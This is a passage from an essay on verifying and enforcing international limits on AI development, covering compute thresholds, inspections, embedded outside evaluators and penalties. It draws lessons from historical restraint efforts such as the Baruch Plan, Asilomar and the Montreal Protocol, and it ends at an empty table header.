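A system of checks is about as strong as the weakest of these four. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation of any one of three of them, but only a 30 per cent chance for the fourth, a determined cheat would violate the fourth and face a 30 per cent chance of detection.

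Checking compliance starts with each party declaring its chips, data centres and large training runs. A party might refuse to let anyone verify its declaration, but the agreement can define refusal as a violation.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects. Satellites and intelligence agencies can find large data centres and power supplies, though they can't reliably tell what the chips inside are computing. To check this, inspectors could compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done, using instruments such as power meters. The measurements would have to be precise, because a 5 per cent error at a site with 100,000 chips would leave 5,000 unaccounted for, enough for the kind of project Baker and colleagues want to detect.

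Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared work instead of repeating all of it. If 5 per cent of a data centre's records were false and a check always exposed a false one, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5 per cent were false, the chance would be 26 per cent. Sampling therefore suits rules about large projects much better than rules about small ones, because hiding a large project would require falsifying a larger share of the records.

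To check these records, inspectors need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a way to raise the ceiling on inspection:

1. While the chips work, a trusted device or a security feature in the chip produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
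2. The developer later sends the data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Staff can reveal violations that monitoring instruments miss. A whistleblower programme gives them a protected, confidential way to report, and interviews may expose inconsistencies between what a company declared and what its employees did.

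The table combines Baker and colleagues' six methods with Harack and colleagues' estimates of how long the new equipment would take.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has computed | Some leading chips have useful features, but new ones would need several years to spread | Rivals may distrust the manufacturer |
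| Devices on the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged match the declared work | Perhaps several months of focused effort | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to introduce | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
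| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in declarations | Ready with little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and projects | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could reliably verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible. They expect AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check even after five years of effort.

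The estimate of several months seems optimistic for a system that rivals would rely on for their security. Harack and colleagues themselves leave open how long it would take to install network devices on a large scale, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to defeat the technical methods until research advances considerably. The two groups also disagree about how much to rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each of the six methods could verify compliance on its own once fully developed, while Harack and colleagues would use staff reports mainly to support other evidence. Harack and colleagues' approach is safer for a treaty between hostile states, because a government can pressure its citizens to keep quiet.

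Both groups are cautiously optimistic, but their agreement is not fully independent because Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI verification, contributed to both papers. Harack's more recent article (2026, *AI Verification*) still describes what new tools could do if governments built them.

Even perfect verification would show only that a party followed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a model might stay within a limit on training operations and still be dangerous.

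### Why a software loop is harder to check than a stockpile

Inspectors can count missiles and recount them months later, but progress in AI software gives them much less to count. A better training method may consist of a few pages of code that look like any other code, and a developer can start using it almost immediately. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspection would have to be very intrusive to detect something so small and so similar to permitted work. Inspectors would also have to see the discoveries that give a company its lead.

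Outsiders may also see no sign that a company has automated its research. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover developers' internal use of their models or don't specify which measurements companies must report.

Better software also makes limits on compute less effective, which is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research too. If software efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold has to fall 27-fold in three years (3 × 3 × 3) to cover the same capabilities. The next table applies this to a capability that at first requires 100,000 chips for three months.

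| Years after signing | Threshold that catches the same capability | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original threshold | 100,000 |
| 1 | One-third | about 33,000 |
| 2 | One-ninth | about 11,000 |
| 3 | One-27th | about 3,700 |
| 4 | One-81st | about 1,200 |
| 5 | One-243rd | about 400 |

By the fifth year, the project is too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, and faster chips would make this happen sooner. If the parties spend three or four of those years developing and installing the equipment, it may be useful for only a year or two. Harack and colleagues try to avoid this by assuming from the start that software will improve rapidly and that inspectors will need to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

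Lowering the threshold also makes an agreement harder to accept. Far more organisations own 400 chips than own 100,000, and some of them are hospitals, universities and military laboratories. Inspectors must visit more places to have the same chance of detecting a violation, and each visit may expose secrets unrelated to AI. As the amount of inspection needed approaches the most that the parties will tolerate, an agreement that both sides could accept when they signed it may become unacceptable even though neither has cheated.

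The rate of erosion depends on the feedback that the agreement is meant to restrain. If a shortage of research compute cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold, as in the earlier example of a freeze, the threshold would have to fall only about fivefold in three years. If the feedback ran away and efficiency rose threefold, then sixfold, then twelvefold, the threshold would have to fall 216-fold in the same period.

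A fixed threshold in a treaty is a poor choice because governments may need years to renegotiate it. The parties could instead agree to cut the threshold to a third of its value every year unless a technical body finds that efficiency is changing at a different rate. That body would need data held mainly by the companies.

### Evaluators inside a company

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

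Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

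The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The last restriction could matter for checking a feedback loop, because METR may be able to measure that a new model is more efficient but not find out why. It could therefore probably check a limit on the pace of progress more easily than a ban on a particular kind of research.

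Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and won't need approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

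Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November study of its pace, but METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed another Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance.

Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, publishing the evidence would strengthen the feedback METR was trying to measure. McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, so the study does not test their access.

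An evaluator who sees companies' secrets but publishes only conclusions could play the same role for companies as a neutral data centre might for states. But competitors have to trust the evaluator, and CNA reports that experts question the independence of evaluators chosen by the companies they examine. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator.

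In May, METR said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Even so, a foreign government would have little reason to rely on a Californian nonprofit that Anthropic selected. An international agreement would need evaluators whom every party had approved and who had the right to interview staff in private, which METR has asked developers to allow.

### Answering a violation

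Inspection deters cheating only if detected violations have consequences. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States often hesitates to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In the earlier example, even if inspectors caught every violation, cheating would still be worthwhile unless the other side withdrew the reward at least 65 per cent of the time.

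Governments have a good reason to hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites a year and one of them is cheating. If the checks detect a real violation 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 1 per cent of the time, they will produce about ten false alarms a year and, in most years, one true alarm, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out of their model by assuming that inspectors never accuse a state that has complied.

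Graduated penalties let the parties respond quickly without treating every alarm as proof of a violation. An unexplained gap in the records could lead to an immediate extra inspection, and a refusal to admit inspectors could stop deliveries of new chips. After a confirmed forbidden training run, the violator could lose access to shared technology and the use of its largest data centres. The parties should agree on these steps in advance, since they may not have time to negotiate during a crisis. They should also be able to skip the early steps when the evidence is strong and the danger is close.

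Supply cut-offs suit AI because so few companies can make advanced chips, but they work slowly. At the rates in the overhang example, a country that could buy no more chips would still triple its effective compute each year through better software, compared with a 7.5-fold increase if it kept buying them. To stop a project under way, the other parties would have to restrict chips the violator already has.

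Some hardware that checks compliance could also enforce it by refusing to run forbidden work. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controlled such hardware could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, each additional approval gives somebody another opportunity to delay.

If a party violates an AI agreement, penalties that slow the violator are better than releasing all parties from the agreement. The traditional response to an arms violation is to build the same weapon. In AI, this may protect the victim's relative position but bring back the shared danger that led the parties to sign. The new race may also be faster than the old one if both sides have stored up unused compute.

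For a response to prevent a forbidden capability, rather than punish it afterwards,

detection time + control lag < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation to its first sign, when the control lag begins. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days. Monthly inspections may take 30 days to detect it, and it then takes 20 days to confirm the violation, 25 to decide on a response, and 10 to shut down the chips. The total is 85 days, so the shutdown comes five days before the run would finish.

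A year later, software that is three times as efficient can do the same training on the same chips in 30 days, so the violator could finish before the next monthly inspection. The parties could restore the 90 days by cutting the permitted number of chips to a third, or they could replace monthly visits with continuous monitoring and agree on an automatic response. Continuous monitoring alone would not be enough, because confirmation, decision and shutdown would still take 55 days.

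When breakout is immediate, as it is for a company that must wait before using its newest model for research, penalties can only deter violations. If a violation is worth $100 million to the company and has a 40 per cent chance of being detected and punished, the fine must exceed $250 million to deter it. A company that expects to win the race might accept almost any fine. The penalty would then have to reduce its lead, for example by suspending its research.

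A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after giving notice. States may refuse to sign without one, but a badly written clause would let a party withdraw to gain an advantage it could not get by cheating. All limits and inspections should therefore stay in force throughout the notice period, which should be long enough for the other parties to prepare for what the departing party could do after leaving. If they need six months to strengthen their defences and the departing party could reach the forbidden capability two months after leaving, the notice period should be at least four months.

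## Learning from earlier attempts at restraint

Scientists and governments have tried several times since the 1930s to restrain technologies they feared. They had no growth models and rarely measured how fast the danger was rising, but we can still ask whether each measure would have contained the danger and whether everyone able to defeat the measure agreed to it.

### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. In March 1939, experiments at Columbia University and in Paris showed that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. A chain reaction now looked possible, and Szilard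 feared that Germany would be first to build a bomb that used one.

A month earlier, he had written to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America keep such results among themselves. Enrico Fermi, who worked in the same building as Szilard, wanted to publish. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, records that the leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back, but Joliot refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year.

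The plan needed every capable laboratory to take part, so it failed when one refused. It also offered Joliot nothing in exchange for the credit he would lose. Within days of his group's paper in April 1939, two physicists in Hamburg told the German army that a bomb might be possible.

Physicists in the United States censored themselves fairly completely from the second half of 1940, when the war had made the danger obvious. This may have done some good. Szilard withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American physicists no longer appeared in the journals, and guessed why.

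MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a study by Katja Grace, who set out to check the popular story that Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and reduced the risk. He certainly foresaw them, but it is much less clear that he reduced the risk, because in August 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research. Once Szilard could not keep the knowledge from Germany, he wanted America to build the weapons first. The German programme never progressed far, so the threat that drove the American project turned out to be much smaller than feared.

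### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, only the United States had the bomb. Many people expected a nuclear arms race, and for about a year governments seriously discussed handing the technology to an international body.

The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written largely by consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors could never police national nuclear industries well enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep their power stations and research. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because anyone else operating a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

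The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them. The consultants had less success with "denaturing", a treatment meant to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs. They admitted in the report that a skilled country might reverse it, and denaturing later proved impossible in the way they had hoped.

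President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before doing so. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that violators be sure to face punishment and that no country be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the treaty would require countries to destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

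The two plans differed on what should come first. Baruch wanted the United States to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, while Gromyko wanted the bombs gone at the start. Either order would have left one side exposed if the agreement broke down early.

| Plan | What the United States would have given up by then | What the Soviet Union would have given up by then |
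|---|---|---|
| Baruch: control first | Some scientific information | Secrecy about its uranium and its nuclear research |
| Gromyko: disarmament first | All its bombs | Nothing that anyone could check |

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, told Truman at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet government also feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. The Americans similarly objected to Gromyko's plan because it required them to give up their bombs, which were their main answer to the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

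Smaller stages might have helped. The plan that American diplomats took to Moscow in December 1945 let the parties begin one stage before finishing the last, so that neither would have to complete its concessions before the other started. But when the Secretary of State left the passages on stages out of the version he presented, Truman was angry and made him put them back. Such different concessions are also hard to divide into equal parts. A country can hand over a tenth of its bombs, but once it has shown inspectors where its laboratories are, it can't take the information back.

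Baruch defended his position on the veto by arguing that there would be little time for debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Wallace answered that the veto made no difference, because the other countries could respond to a treaty violation as they chose, including by war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree with Wallace. War was the only real punishment for a great power, and no voting rule could make it easier. *Time* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

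The clause still made agreement less likely. The United States and its allies had a majority at the United Nations, so for the Soviet Union, giving up the veto meant letting its rivals decide whether it was guilty. Baruch put most of his effort into a demand that gained him little and that the Soviets were almost certain to refuse. Because he had told the American public how important the demand was, he had little room to drop it.

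Soviet diplomats changed what they said about inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies under the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, warns against reading this as a sign that Stalin was willing to agree. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

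On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the plan had effectively failed. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

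Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. In their view, Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to his state's survival. American support for an agreement was also weaker than it appeared. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Each side had expected to do well enough without an agreement, so neither was willing to concede much to get one.

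The number of nuclear weapons then rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling at least every 16 months on average. Governments later settled for less ambitious measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. This is fair for the spread of weapons to new countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the partial measures did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that mattered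 most in 1946.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists take a gene from one organism and insert it into another. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

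In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how work could resume.

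They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. A biologist could move genes between harmless bacteria in an ordinary laboratory, but needed sealed rooms for more dangerous work, and a few experiments remained off limits. They also added a second barrier by using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an accident would require both barriers to fail. The rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 required a certified weakened strain to have less than a one in 100 million chance of passing on its inserted gene outside the laboratory.

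Everyone had reason to accept the arrangement. The pause lasted only seven months, nearly all researchers could go back to work afterwards, and the NIH paid for so much of the American research that it could enforce the rules by withholding grants. The arrangement was also easy to reverse, and the NIH relaxed the rules step by step from 1978 after further experiments revealed no special danger.

Asilomar is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It shows that a small community can agree on precautions quickly, but because the feared organisms turned out to be mostly harmless, nobody learned whether the precautions would have contained a dangerous one.

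The conference also settled a narrow question, since the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Berg later defended this choice, saying that safety was urgent and the other matters still seemed distant. Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, and her colleagues have since argued that the scientists also decided which questions the public could ask when they treated genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety.

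The critics are right that a safety rule can't settle whether a society wants a technology. But a wider meeting might not have reached any agreement in 1975, since people can agree to keep a technology in a sealed room even when they disagree about its purpose. Leaving out weapons was a more serious omission, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that used the same techniques to make diseases more dangerous. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists need to act before companies dominate a field, because afterwards it is too late.

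### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that escaped replicators might consume living things faster than anyone could stop them, which he called "gray goo". This growth would be exponential but not runaway in the strict sense, because the doubling time stays constant. Even so, doubling every 1,000 seconds would be too fast for people to respond in time.

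People who took the idea seriously disagreed about the remedy. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment". He wanted researchers to give up certain kinds of knowledge in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics, with inspections to verify this. The same year, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines that would let the work continue as long as developers built no replicator able to survive in the natural environment. They could, for example, make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or on continuously transmitted instructions.

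Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought the machines were impossible. He argued that a device that placed atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that there was no room for them, and that they would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the machinery inside living cells already builds complicated molecules to order. Smalley answered that this machinery works only in water and can make only a limited range of materials. In their final exchange, in 2003, he accused Drexler of frightening children.

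This disagreement left little to negotiate. Smalley saw harm and no benefit in any restriction, and he thought talk of gray goo threatened public support for useful chemistry. Joy thought the Foresight guidelines let people continue towards a catastrophe. Nobody could settle the matter for them either, because a US National Research Council committee reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do.

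A conditional rule might have suited all of them better. Someone who thinks a machine is impossible loses nothing by promising not to release it, and could also agree that a specified demonstration, such as a device that builds a working copy of itself, would trigger stricter limits. The ban on replicators that could survive in the wild came close to this, but no government that funded nanotechnology made it binding. Funding went mostly to new materials, and nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described, so the absence of a disaster is no evidence that the guidelines worked. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators, which removed much of the original reason for alarm.

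### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were safe, cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The main parties were the countries that made CFCs and the large developing countries that might start making much more.

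The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger easier to believe, though negotiators did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

Substitutes for CFCs made it easier to agree on limits. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. Companies said they could develop alternatives within several years if regulation created a market. An American producer that expected limits at home also had good reason to want its foreign competitors to face the same limits.

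The United States government estimated that, even if no other country joined, cutting CFCs would bring Americans more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. This made restraint far easier to start than it was between rival nuclear powers, where a country that disarmed alone expected to lose.

Trade measures gave countries that preferred to stay out a reason to join. Members would stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from non-members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 5 by staying out and loses 1 for each trading partner that has joined. It stays out when three partners have joined but wants to join when six have. Its membership then raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries, so positive feedback can work in favour of restraint too.

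China and India still thought the terms unfair, since rich countries had caused most of the damage. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties added a fund to pay their costs, which served as a side payment. It started at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both did by 1992.

The parties also strengthened the treaty as they learned more, replacing the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out in 1990 and bringing the date forward in 1992. Every country has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some cheating did occur, and emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012. Scientists took about six years to detect it, but they could do so from atmospheric measurements,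 without entering any factories. Using measurements published in 2018 and 2019, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspection on its territory, and the United States did not insist on it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it judged that they had little military value.

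The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, almost 20 years after Biopreparat began.

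This makes Baruch's worry about the veto look more reasonable. Removing the veto would have made little difference to punishing a great power in 1946, but the proposals that the UN commission adopted that December also barred any government from using a veto to obstruct inspection, according to a text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The biological treaty had no such protection. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating it but never took the case to the Security Council.

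In the 1990s, countries tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, so inspectors would have needed to look very closely to tell them apart. Countries had accepted the treaty largely because it required so little of them. It was still useful because it gave countries that wanted to renounce the weapons a common rule, which most of them appear to have kept.

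### Mirror life

The newest case, mirror bacteria, is still unresolved. Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use one form of each. For example, proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not recognise them. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to fund the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Adamala had been working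 towards a mirror cell but stopped.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. The 38 scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that someone could engineer the bacterium to digest others. Nobody can settle this by experiment without creating a mirror bacterium.

The more practical dispute is over which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 scientists want that research to continue. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a complete mirror organism is so distant that broad restrictions would be premature. The hard case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would be very useful to drug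 makers but would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

Conditions for an agreement on mirror organisms are unusually good. Few laboratories have the skills to make them, nobody sells them, and a country that released one would have no obvious way to protect itself. But a voluntary agreement among researchers would give little protection against a state like the Soviet Union of the 1970s, and it will become harder to keep as the necessary techniques spread.

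### What decided each case

| Attempt | What people feared | Who had to agree | Proposal | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | A German bomb | Every capable laboratory | Stop publishing | Failed for a year, then largely worked in America | One laboratory refused |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear arms race | The United States and the Soviet Union | International ownership of dangerous plants | No agreement | Neither would be the first to become vulnerable |
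| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Escaped bacteria | A small community of biologists | A short pause, then graded containment | Worked as planned | Low cost, and a funder able to enforce the rules |
| Nanotechnology, 1986–2006 | Self-copying machines | Researchers and their funders | Relinquishment or design rules | No binding agreement | No shared view of what was possible |
| Ozone, 1987 | Loss of protection from ultraviolet light | Producers and large developing countries | Cuts, then a phase-out | Ozone is recovering | Substitutes, trade measures and aid |
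| Biological weapons, 1972 | Deliberate epidemics | The major powers | A ban without inspection | Most complied, but the Soviet Union cheated | Poor detection |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Infections that immune systems miss | A few laboratories and their funders | Do not build it | Still open | Not yet known |

Parties agreed more easily when they had little to give up, and they kept complying when someone could detect or punish violations. The seriousness of the danger seems to have mattered less. People feared nuclear war far more than the chemicals in spray cans, but nuclear weapons were worth more to the countries that had to give them up.

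### How much the record can prove

These seven cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered a larger set of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need closer study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argues that history contains a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable.

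AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately altering the climate, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
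- **Nuclear power** in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers**, which might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

CFCs, nanotechnology and various weapons appear on a further list of plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

These surveys disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because they cover only successes. If Maas's 160 cases all hold up and came from 1,600 tempting technologies, people held back 10 per cent of the time, but if there were 16,000, the rate was only 1 per cent. Some cases may also have little to do with restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago, for example, and weak batteries explain that at least as well as any choice people made.

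The investigated cases also suggest that restraint can be a mistake. If AI Impacts' estimates are right, opposition to nuclear power and to deliberate-infection trials has led to many deaths. A long list of abandoned technologies is therefore evidence that people can stop developing a technology, but little evidence that they choose the right ones to stop.

The record may also be biased in the other direction, making uncontrolled technologies look safer than they were, because nobody can study a failure of restraint that left no survivors. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation and recommend learning from how people reasoned and bargained instead of relying on the outcome, which is advice that suits all seven cases.

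### How far the cases resemble a technology that speeds itself up

None of the restrained technologies did much of the research needed to improve itself. In the nuclear race, each side's buildup spurred the other's, as Richardson's equations describe, but people still did the physics needed to design better bombs. CFCs had no comparable feedback. Bacteria in a laboratory copy themselves, but they don't design more dangerous strains. Genetic engineering comes closest, because engineered bacteria now make many of the enzymes that genetic engineers use, though the human work has remained the slowest step. Drexler's machines might have built better machines very quickly, but they never existed.

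Slow growth gave the ozone negotiators time. The treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and yearly output of the two main CFCs was then about the same as it had been at the time of the warning. A capability that doubled every four months would have grown about 550 billion-fold in those 13 years.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Governments controlled nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. Uranium and bomb tests are easier to monitor than AI development. An extra bomb becomes less valuable once a country can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which a further lead in AI stops being useful. These differences make restraint harder, but today's great powers know more about one another than Truman and Stalin did, and their interests conflict less completely.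 *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. But Stalin had little desire for any agreement, so that failure is better evidence about superpower rivalry in 1946 than about international control in general.

The ozone treaty's procedure for tightening its own limits may be the part of the record most worth copying. The parties can vote to bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list, and the vote binds every member without ratification by each parliament. But their first two revisions came two years apart, which would be much too slow for a capability that doubled every few months. An agreement on a self-accelerating technology would need a body able to change the limits within weeks, and the parties would have to give it that power before they knew how the body would use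 it.

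## Judging the attempts to agree over AI

No agreement over AI yet contains a binding limit on the pace of research, and none has a body able to change limits within weeks. The attempts so far consist of letters, essays, talks and voluntary promises, most of them from the second half of 2026.

| Date | Attempt | Who backed it | What binds them | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
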